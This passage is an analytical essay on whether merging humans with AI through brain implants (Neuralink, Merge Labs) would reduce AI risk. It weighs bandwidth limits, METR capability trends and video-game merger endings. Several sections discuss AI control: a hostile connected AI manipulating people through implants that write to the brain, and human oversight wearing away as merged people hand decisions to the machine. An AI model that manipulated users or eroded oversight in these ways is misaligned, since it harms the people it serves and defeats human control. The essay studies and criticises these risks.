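If that happened to one person, and the brain stayed the same size, it would account for a millionth of the new mind's intelligence. By this crude measure, the mind would be 99.9999 per cent machine. As with Marta the baker, that wouldn't prove the person had lost control, but the brain would need a very reliable way to overrule the rest of the mind.

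Kurzweil talks much less about danger than Musk and Altman do. When he became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up, in September 2026, he said that people exist to "go to greater frontiers, expand who we are". Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil regards smartphones as a barrier between people and AI and wants to merge the phone with the brain. Subsense hopes to do this without surgery. The user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap full of magnetic coils would use them to read or stimulate neurons. The company has shown a non-working mock-up of the cap. It has raised $27 million and is still experimenting on mice.

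### Three meanings of "merge"

The proposals use one word for at least three things:

| Meaning | Closest proposal | Do the person and the AI stop acting separately? |
|---|---|---|
| A faster interface | Musk's high-bandwidth link (2017) | No |
| A lasting partnership | Altman's close friendship with a chatbot (2017) | No |
| One joined mind | Musk's third layer of the brain (2016), and perhaps Kurzweil's merge by 2045 | Yes |

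Only a joined mind would match the endings of *Deus Ex* and *Observation*. A lasting partnership is more like the one between Ryder and SAM in *Mass Effect: Andromeda*, though Altman's version wouldn't need an implant. A faster interface is better equipment, and using one to send messages by thought is no more a merger with the computer than typing quickly is.

The three can lead into one another. Wait But Why imagines several levels at which a brain might use the internet. At one level, a person knows a fact when she wants it and can't tell whether it came from the cloud or her own memory. At the highest, she could download *Moby Dick* and have opinions about it as though she had read it. An interface is then hard to distinguish from a joined mind, because the machine is supplying some of her thoughts. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam told Wait But Why that all the levels were possible,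 but the highest would take a very long time, if it ever came.

A successful experiment with a brain–computer interface is some evidence that faster interfaces are coming, but much weaker evidence for joined minds, which would require a machine to do things to a brain that no current implant attempts.

### From an electrode to a cursor

Neuralink's implant lets a paralysed person move a cursor, and it works roughly like this:

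1. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews very fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.
2. Electrodes on the threads lie right beside neurons. When a neuron fires, it produces a small electrical pulse, which the nearest electrodes pick up.
3. A device about the size of a quarter, set into the skull, sends the signals to a computer by a wireless link.
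4. The person tries to move, or thinks about moving. Software called a decoder works out the intended movement from the pattern of pulses and turns it into a command for the cursor.
5. The person sees where the cursor has gone and corrects it, as anyone does with a mouse.

The decoder has to learn which pulses go with which intended movements. Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second when the user tries to move right and 10 times when he tries to move left, while its neighbour does the opposite. If the first is firing quickly and the second slowly, he is probably trying to move right. Relying on just two neurons would often produce errors, so a decoder combines signals from many. It learns the patterns in practice sessions, when the engineers already know what he is trying to do.

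When he plays chess, the implant detects that he wants the cursor to move towards a bishop. It doesn't detect what he plans to do with the piece, so it does much less than read his mind.

Most implants also cover only one small area. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* explains that doctors put them in the motor cortex to restore control of a cursor or in a speech area to restore speech. Even the most advanced electrodes go only a few millimetres deep and record only nearby neurons. Going deeper risks more damage, and scar tissue can weaken the signal over time.

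### Neuralink's patients and trials

Noland Arbaugh became Neuralink's first patient on 28 January 2024. An accident at a lake in 2016 had left him paralysed from the neck down, and he had used computers by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Vance writes that he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg and wasn't much bothered about having his skull opened, but worried mainly about how his mother would take it if something went wrong. He chose to have the implant knowing that it would be the worst the company would ever make.

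The early hardware had serious problems. Musk said about 400 of the second patient's 1,024 electrodes were giving signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In Arbaugh, between 80 and 85 per cent had malfunctioned, which would leave roughly 150 to 200 working. Playing chess with so few is impressive, but a human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and a link of this size to a small patch of it is far from Musk's third layer.

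Neuralink has since grown quickly, from 12 participants in September 2025 to 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters. The company announced in November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30. When it had seven users, Neurotech Reports put it far behind an older firm, Blackrock Neurotech, by number of users.

The same November announcement said the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given permission for LINK, which Neuralink calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage test a company uses to show regulators that a device is safe and effective. People with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman writes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that even a successful trial wouldn't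 automatically allow the company to sell it.

Musk's dates have been too early so far. In 2019 he hoped to have implants in paralysed people by the end of 2020, but the first person received one more than three years after that. In April 2017 he told Wait But Why that people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in "about 8 to 10 years" (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators. In late 2026 Neuralink is still seeking approval for patients.

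Implants will be harder to justify for healthy people. Kenneth Shepard, who studies BCIs at Columbia University, told Axios in 2019 that the FDA approves an implant only if its benefits far outweigh its risks, and that any surgical implant carries a lot of risk. An office worker with two working hands would gain far less from the operation than Arbaugh, who could use a computer without a stick in his mouth afterward.

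### Turning attempted speech into words

Neuralink's other main study, VOICE, is for people who can't speak. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists a start in October 2025 and an expected end in October 2028. When a participant tries to talk, the software decodes phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. It then assembles them into words and can play the words in a copy of the person's own voice.

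On 28 October 2026, Neuralink announced that one participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8 per cent and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The news report 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) gives the error rate as about one wrong word in 17. At 75 words a minute, that is about four mistakes a minute. The trial is planned to include about six people. Its main measure is harm from the device or the surgery over 12 months, and speech is a secondary measure.

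University teams had already produced similar results, and the Chinese commentator 老孙去也 (2026) compares several of them in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. In 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with an error rate of 23.8 per cent, also with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The same year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute with a woman who spoke through an animated face on a screen. Neuralink's result is far more accurate than Stanford's but slightly slower than San Francisco's, though the teams used different electrodes and tests, so the results aren't directly comparable. Neuralink also hasn't said whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak, or whether it gave the participant the sentences in advance. Prepared sentences are much easier to decode than spontaneous conversation.

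The most convincing result for everyday use comes from the University of California, Davis. A man with ALS used the university's brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, an average of between six and seven hours a day, and produced over 180,000 sentences. He talked to his family, joined video meetings and kept a full-time job. At first researchers had to be there to start the system, but his family learned to do it. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports an accuracy of 99.2 per cent on prompted sentences.

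A decoder with a low error rate can still get important words wrong. If a patient tries to say "I do not want surgery" and the decoder drops "not", it gets only one word in five wrong, but the omission reverses his meaning. This is a modest version of the worry about who decides after a merger. The patient still decides, but other people learn of his decision through software that infers his words, so he needs a quick way to correct its errors.

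By a common estimate, English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so 75 words a minute is about seven bits a second, a little below the ten that Musk gave in Dubai as the human limit. The best speech implants therefore restore something close to the ordinary human speed that he thought would leave us behind. A higher-bandwidth link might one day carry pictures or feelings as well as words, but the user would still have to think of something to send.

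### Merge Labs

Altman helped start Merge Labs, a company that wants to avoid electrodes altogether. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million, though SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) notes that one report put the figure at $250 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity, while OpenAI is an investor and will collaborate on AI models. Another investor is Gabe Newell, co-founder and president of Valve, the games company that runs the online shop Steam, according to Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*.

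Despite its name, the company says its first task is to build a better interface. It plans to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain. Sumner Norman, one of the founders, told Core Memory that ultrasound could show details as small as 100 microns (0.1 mm). Because that is still several times wider than the body of a typical neuron, the team wants to put proteins into neurons that would change how the cells appear on ultrasound when they are active. This would show each cell's activity, information that now comes from an electrode beside the cell.

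Most of this doesn't exist yet in a usable form. The company hasn't said how it would get the proteins into the brain, and Core Memory presumes that it would use gene therapy, which delivers genetic instructions to cells. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a large enough dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first ultrasound device might have to sit under the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain. Alex Blania, another founder, expects the work to take many years.

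Merge Labs will start with patients but wants a product for as many people as possible. Norman says that restoring lost abilities and adding new ones "live on a continuum". He is probably right about the hardware, since a device that reads a paralysed woman's intentions could read anybody's. But people's reasons for using it differ. The paralysed woman wants to do what she could do before her injury, and will know at once whether the device has worked. Someone who wants a new ability has no earlier experience of it to compare, and may have to rely on the company's description of what it will be like.

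### Reading from the brain and writing to it

An implant reads when it records the activity of neurons, and writes when it stimulates them to change that activity. Arbaugh's implant only reads, so he gets feedback in the ordinary way, through his eyes.

Implants can write information to the brain in simple forms. By 2019, according to Axios, experimental devices had let some people feel prosthetic limbs as well as control them, and Neuralink planned to put three devices in the brain's motor area and a fourth in an area that handles touch. Neuralink's next device for writing to the brain is Blindsight, which would stimulate the visual part of the brain to give blind people some sight. It has a new chip with 1,680 channels, according to Neurotech Reports. In September 2026, Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* listed the control and speech trials as active and the vision trial as upcoming. The company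 has tried a visual implant in a blind cat called Kaya.

Even this kind of writing to the brain is crude compared with what a merger ending requires. An implant can make someone see a spot of light, but nobody knows how to give a person a belief this way, such as an opinion of *Moby Dick*. Helios and JC Denton would have to exchange knowledge and values continuously until neither could act without the other.

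An implant that writes to the brain also creates the danger that someone will use it to change what a person thinks or wants. *Wait But Why* imagines a hacker changing a person's vote by making her feel strongly about a candidate, without her ever learning why. In *Mass Effect: Andromeda*, SAM already has a little of this power over Ryder. An implant that only reads the brain can misreport what somebody wants or reveal it to others, but it can't directly change it. Companies can still try to change what people want through screens, and Altman thinks they do.

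Merge Labs eventually hopes to change brain activity as well as detect it. Mikhail Shapiro, whose laboratory at Caltech developed much of the company's early technology, says ultrasound might be able to do both. Norman wants an interface that covers all of a person's experience, "both input and output". If such an interface ever worked, it would be a much better candidate for a joined mind than anything Neuralink has put in a patient.

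Journalists sometimes write as though the merger had already happened. Vance says that while other people talk to AI through chat windows, Arbaugh "would have it fused right into his brain", and connects this with the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. The implant's threads are in Arbaugh's brain, but the software that decodes his signals, which is a kind of AI, runs on a computer outside his head and works out where he wants the cursor. To ask a chatbot something, he still has to move the cursor to the right window, enter his question and read the answer on the screen. If somebody switched the implant off, he would have to go back to the stick, which is a much worse way of doing this.

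## Whether merging would reduce the risk from AI

Musk and Altman both recommend merging as a protection against AI, though neither has set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from what they have said, it has five premises:

1. AI will become far more capable than people.
2. AI is dangerous to people because it is separate from them.
3. Slow communication keeps the two separate.
4. A person and an AI with a fast enough link would act on human aims.
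5. The link will arrive in time and reach enough people.

The argument needs all five conditions to hold. For example, a perfect link would protect nobody if it arrived ten years too late, and a link that arrived in time would be worse than none if it let the machine take over the person.

### Whether separation is the danger

The claim that AI will far surpass people is the easiest to accept. AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but is still weaker at judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. So a person can still contribute something to a partnership with an AI, but it would be rash to base a safety plan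 on that continuing.

As an analogy for what might come next, Musk told Axios that when humans became much cleverer than the other primates, they pushed the rest into small corners of the world, and that very few gorillas remain. This is a good reason to worry about something cleverer than us, but it doesn't show that separation is the problem. People cut down the gorillas' forests because they want the land and don't care enough about gorillas. Being able to communicate faster with people would help the gorillas only if people cared what they said.

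Altman expects conflict for a different reason, which is that humans and AI would both want to be dominant. In a 2016 interview with the New Yorker, which the philosopher Émile Torres quotes in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he said that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". The Catalyst in *Mass Effect 3* also assumes that two kinds of mind must end up fighting. Altman's reason is more believable than the Catalyst's but gives less support to merging, because humans are a single species and have still fought one another for dominance throughout recorded history. If merged people still wanted to be dominant, they would also be rivals, and they would be better armed. Altman hopes for one team whose members care about each other, but he doesn't explain how a merge would make them care.

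The premise is stronger if merging makes the AI depend on a person. An AI that couldn't function without a living person would have a reason to keep that person alive, whatever its other goals. But a fast link doesn't create this dependence. Engineers would have to build an AI that can't run alone, and every AI company would have to accept that limitation. Any AI not joined to a person would be as separate as before, and one dangerous AI might be enough to cause the harm that merging was meant to prevent.

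### Ten bits a second

Musk relies mostly on the claim about speed. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he said that AI could communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second while people manage only bits. He said even a harmless AI would get bored waiting for us, and compared it to "talking to a tree". He thought an implant might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in about five years.

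Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected evidence about how fast people really are. They put human thought and action at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They count only the differences that matter to a task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. They take a word as five characters, and each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter:

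2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing, since the text comes out the same.

By this method, Neuralink's 75 words a minute works out at 1.25 × 5 × 1 = 6.25 bits a second. Dividing Musk's trillion bits a second for computers by that figure gives:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 6.25 = 160 billion

The implant's user would therefore need 160 billion seconds, or about 5,000 years, to send as much as the computer sends in one second. Even over the megabit link that Musk hopes for, sending that much would take eleven and a half days.

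The comparison is unfair to people, though. Musk's trillion bits a second includes everything a cable can carry, even repetition and noise, whereas the implant's 6.25 includes only meaningful choices. People do much better by the first measure. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. A fairer test would apply their method of counting meaningful choices to both sides. An AI that wrote 100 words a second would then produce 500 bits a second, or 80 times the implant's rate. That gap is still large, and it grows if somebody runs several copies of the AI, but it is far smaller than a factor of 160 billion.

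A faster implant would close the gap only if the delay comes from speaking and typing. To find out, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder took in the cube's position, about 65 bits of information, in 5.5 seconds. That is roughly 12 bits a second, hardly faster than typing. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. The highest rates in their survey, for recognising objects, are between 30 and 50.

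Many people feel that they have far more in their minds than they can ever express, which Zheng and Meister call "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though they could do them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel agrees that the limit seems to be biological in *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Even *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle's post for the implant maker Paradromics, describes a bottleneck of under 50 bits a second.

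All these measurements come from people with ordinary bodies, so people might have a faster inner stream of thought that nobody has measured. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves this question open but doubts that more electrodes would speed people up by nearly as much as Musk wants. The early gains can be large, because extra electrodes make decoding more accurate and spare the user the effort of moving, but after that the user still has to work out what she wants to say.

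An implant might also shorten the delay between deciding and acting. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk predicting that within a year or two an implant user would beat a professional gamer for this reason. But quicker reactions wouldn't make a match against an AI fair. Zheng and Meister estimate that a professional player of the strategy game *StarCraft* operates at about 10 bits a second, and note that AI programs may enter tournaments against people only if they are slowed to a human rate.

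Slow speech is also less of an obstacle to control than Musk supposes. A general can order a retreat in one word, and Musk himself told Fridman that a single word can convey a great deal to someone who already has the idea in mind. Checking whether a powerful AI has done as it was told is much harder, and this requires information to travel from the AI to the human. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, so a fast reader could check about one-eleventh of what the AI in the example writes. A faster connection wouldn't help her, because she couldn't understand the text any faster.

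### Which part would set the aims

Musk uses the brain to argue that people could stay in charge of something much cleverer than themselves. He told Fridman that the cortex is far smarter than the limbic system, yet spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy. If he is right, every human brain already has a clever part that works for a simpler one. The digital layer he wants to add could serve both, with humans as the "source of will".

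However, the cortex doesn't always serve the simpler layer of the brain beneath it. People fast for religious reasons, and they invent drugs that dull their own appetites. Through these drugs, the cortex changes the drives of the simpler layer, and an AI layer might similarly change what the whole person wants. An AI could also keep running without its human, whereas the cortex dies if the rest of the brain does.

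Pleasing the limbic system is also a poor account of what people want. Websites pleased Altman's, but he wrote in 2017 that he had been chasing "the dual dopamine hits of likes and outrage" online and that he put his anger to productive use less often than before.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom doubted that brain implants would do much for healthy people, because surgery is dangerous and a computer outside the head can provide most of the same benefits. Our eyes already supply more data than we can use, so a faster supply wouldn't make us think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. Those parts make up nearly all of the brain, so upgrading them would mean building an artificial brain, and there would be little reason to put it inside a person.

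Bostrom was asking whether implants would lead to superintelligence, but his reasoning also applies to whether human aims would survive a merger. If the machine does nearly all the thinking, the person's aims will survive only if somebody has built the machine to respect them. Working out how to build such a machine is the control problem, which Musk hoped merging might solve. If developers know how to build one, they can use it safely without putting it in anyone's head, and a brain is one of the worst places to put an AI they don't know how to control.

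A defender of merging could reply that people can start with a weak AI that engineers understand well, then strengthen it gradually, stopping if anything goes wrong. This is sensible but slow. While they tested each step, other companies would be building stronger AIs with no human attached.

Making the pair fast also conflicts somewhat with keeping it under the person's control. Jiang points out that an implant with more electrodes would pick up many things its user hasn't decided to say or do, such as words she is considering, movements she is about to cancel and moods she would rather keep private. Suppose Marta, the baker with an AI in her head, is briefly furious at an assistant who has burnt the morning's bread. An AI that acted on her brain activity at once could sack him before she calmed down, but if it waited for her to decide, it would have to work at her speed.

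A link that can write to the brain might let a hacker change what the user wants, and the connected AI could do the same if its aims were bad. People can distrust what they read on a screen, but they would find it much harder to distrust a feeling that seemed to be their own. Connecting a hostile AI to a billion brains would therefore make it easier for the AI to manipulate humanity.

Even a well-behaved AI might leave the human part with little to do. Suppose the machine half of a merged stockbroker can choose a trade in a thousandth of a second, and the human half takes one second to approve it. The pair completes about one trade a second, while the machine alone could make a thousand. Her firm will notice the delay, especially if its competitors have stopped requiring their brokers' approval. She might agree to approve trades in batches, then to approve only a general policy, and then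 to review the policy once a year.

The human slows the merged system down, and people remove what slows them down when they are losing to a competitor, so this can happen without anyone being malicious. Musk's remark about the tree also applies. If an AI would find it tedious to wait for a slow human outside the system, it would find it just as tedious to wait for one inside.

Chess is a mild precedent for merging with an AI. For some years, a strong player with a computer could beat the computer alone. Programs are now so good that a player who overrules one is usually making a mistake. A merged person could keep her veto over the AI out of principle, but it would leave her worse off every day.

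### Whether the link could arrive in time

METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizons of public models have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that they are tidier than most jobs, so an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do everyone's work for a day.

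Speech implants, by contrast, have become much more accurate since 2023 but no faster. At METR's current rate, the time horizon would double ten times in three years, a roughly thousandfold increase.

The number of people with implants is growing, but not quickly enough. Neuralink's total has doubled about every eleven months since September 2025. At that pace, the company would need 25 more doublings, or until about 2049, to go from about 30 people to a billion, and only if surgeons, robots and regulators could keep up. Companies that avoid surgery might spread their devices faster, but Merge Labs expects to need many years before it has a device.

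ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

The novelist Ramez Naam objects that real work is far messier than METR's tests. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

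This is a serious criticism of the forecasts, but it would add less time for developing implants than one might expect. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam also finds that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than extrapolated, so the delay could be several years, but Neuralink would need decades.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic, a leading AI company, are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

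Supporters of merging could welcome the speed-up, because a very capable AI might design a better implant than any human team. The AI probably would help, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the device harmed anyone. If people need a superhuman AI to design the merger, they will have to live alongside that AI before they can merge. They would also be relying on the AI's own account of what the procedure does, roughly as Shepard relies on the Catalyst's.

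### Ball's defence

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, describes a more modest kind of merging that avoids many of these difficulties. *Humanity's Next Leap* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) compares AI to writing. Before people could write, they had no way to look at their own thoughts, so they must have struggled to follow a long chain of reasoning. Writing changed the human mind without surgery. Ball thinks earphones or headsets that pick up crude brain signals might change it again, and that a better way of using AI might be enough on its own.

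He expects each person to end up like the head of a company with thousands of AI employees. He believes augmentation "is likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with what AI unleashes, though he admits nobody knows whether it would work.

Ball's idea suggests a good answer to Zheng and Meister. Ten bits a second is enough to choose one of about a thousand options each second. A person choosing letters of the alphabet at that rate would convey little, but a person choosing among finished plans for a hospital could accomplish a great deal. People might therefore keep up with AI by thinking in larger units, as Ball hopes, without thinking faster.

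People directing AI employees would still have to understand the plans they approve. If a chief executive approves a thousand-page proposal after reading only the title, somebody else has mostly made a very large decision. Comparing AI to writing is reassuring partly because a page has no aims of its own and doesn't change while its author checks it. A thousand AI employees would be harder to check, and Ball accepts that they may interact in ways we can't understand in detail.

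Ball's merge also keeps minds separate, since the head of a company and her staff can still act separately. If it made people safer, it would be by keeping them competent to supervise AIs that remain distinct from them. This seems a more promising use for brain-computer interfaces than Musk's, and it doesn't depend on separation being dangerous.

Musk's other defence is that Neuralink could help to prevent a monopoly on AI. If millions of people had AI working closely with them, they might be able to resist a company or a dictator that tried to control everyone else. Each person and their AI would only need to be roughly as capable as their rivals, not to think at a terabit a second. But a very large number of people would need the implant, and ordinary AI assistants might spread the same power sooner and more cheaply.

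None of these objections is a reason to stop making implants for patients. An implant that lets a paralysed woman talk to her family is worth making whether or not it reduces the risk from AI.

### Torres's charge that merging is extinction

Torres thinks that Altman's best case would be a catastrophe. If people became digital beings, they would be a different species, so in Torres's view the merge that Altman presents as the only way to avoid human extinction would itself cause it. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that the extreme version of the merge was uploading our brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." According to Torres, Altman signed up with the start-up Nectome in 2018 to have his brain digitised when he dies.

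This is a fair objection to uploading, particularly if Schneider is right that the person wouldn't survive it, but it is much weaker against everything else Altman calls a merge. Torres says friendship with a chatbot isn't a true merge and that Altman really means something more radical. Perhaps Altman does, but Noland Arbaugh is as human as he was before surgeons put electrodes in his brain.

The word "extinction" can also mislead, because it usually suggests that everybody dies. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear gradually, with each generation choosing to change itself a little more and everyone living a long life. If altering a species' biology were enough to make it extinct, Synthesis would count as the extinction of every species in the galaxy, yet nearly everyone who was alive beforehand is still alive in the epilogue. Something might still be lost, and people may reasonably want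 ordinary humans to exist in a thousand years, but the loss of a form of life is different from the deaths of eight billion people.

Torres adds that, according to Altman, anyone who refuses to merge will end up enslaved. This goes further than the quotation, in which Altman was describing a world where nobody merges and didn't say what would happen to individuals who declined. The worry about those individuals is still a good one, whatever Altman thinks of them.

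### What the games take for granted

A game's writers can make a premise true just by writing it into the story. *Deus Ex* and *Mass Effect 3* both do this with several of the premises that are most problematic outside games.

| Premise | The Helios ending | Synthesis | Outside the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people | Granted | Granted | Likely, and already true of some tasks |
| Separation is the danger | Hardly used, since the main danger is corrupt human rulers | The Catalyst asserts it, but the quarians and the geth are evidence against it | Altman asserts it |
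| A fast link can join two minds | Granted, as soon as JC agrees | Granted, by a beam of light | Implants decode about 75 words a minute |
| The pair keeps human aims | Partly granted, since Helios seeks a human partner | Mostly granted in the epilogue, though Wreav's wishes may have changed | Nobody knows |
| The link arrives in time | Granted | Granted, in the last minutes of the war | Unlikely at the present pace |
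| It reaches enough people | One person is enough for the plan | Granted, since it reaches everyone at once | A little over 30 people have worked with Neuralink |

The most generous of these assumptions is that Helios wants a partner. It has network access, enormous ability and a body of its own in the machines at Area 51, but it still thinks it needs JC. Unlike the broker in the example above, JC never has to justify the time he takes, because Helios asks for him. Musk's "source of will" would put people in a similar position. To rely on it, developers would have to know how to make a superhuman AI want human guidance and keep wanting it.

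The Synthesis ending of *Mass Effect 3* changes everybody at the same moment, so no merged government faces an unmerged one. The game therefore leaves out the years in which some people have merged and others haven't, which might well be the most dangerous part of a real merger.

*Invisible War* depicts delay more realistically, because JC's merger takes twenty years to get working and the world has to manage without him during that time.

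A player can reasonably choose either merger and still think Musk's plan is a poor one. In the games, the player knows that the link works and that the AI has agreed to it, but a customer considering an implant for safety would not know either of these things.

### Who could afford an implant and who could refuse one

Price is more likely than a deliberate ban to keep most people from merging. Health systems may pay for an operation that lets a paralysed man speak, but they have little reason to pay for one that makes a lawyer quicker. Torres doubts that most people would get the chance to merge, because the billionaires who controlled the technology would keep it for themselves, but billionaires haven't usually made their money that way. Musk sells cars to anyone who can pay, and Merge Labs says it wants a product for as many people as possible.

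A high initial price might not matter for a luxury, since rich people bought the first mobile phones and nearly everyone has one now. It would matter more for a device that makes its owner better at earning money, because the first owners could use their advantage to stay ahead. Merged people would then make everyone else irrelevant, which is what merging was supposed to stop AI from doing.

If implants became cheap, they might be harder to refuse. Suppose three of an office's ten translators get an interface that lets them finish twice as much work, and the manager raises everyone's target to match. The other seven are free to refuse an implant, but they may lose their jobs if they do. They would sign a consent form before the operation, whereas nobody in *Mass Effect 3* is asked to consent, but a person who agrees in order to keep paying the rent doesn't have much of a choice.

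Ball says this worries him more than anything about the merge. He hopes people will be able to opt out for medical, religious or family reasons, but suspects that those who merge will outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He is deeply sceptical of regulation and thinks how people merge is their own business, but he concludes that the market alone won't protect people who refuse and that governments will eventually have to step in. He also wants stronger legal protection for personal data, and asks what a subpoena would look like if the police could demand a record of what was going on in somebody's mind.

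People who agreed to merge might also lose the technology later or become unable to afford it. Zheng and Meister describe blind patients who still have eye implants made by companies that later went out of business. Someone who relied on an implant for her memory or her job would be worse off than these patients if its maker failed, doubled the subscription price or changed the software's purpose.

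A law could forbid employers to require implants, guarantee that public services stay usable without them, and make manufacturers pay for removal. It would work best if most countries adopted it, because a government that believed a rival's officials and soldiers were merging would be under the same pressure as the seven translators, and might decide that letting its own people refuse was too risky.
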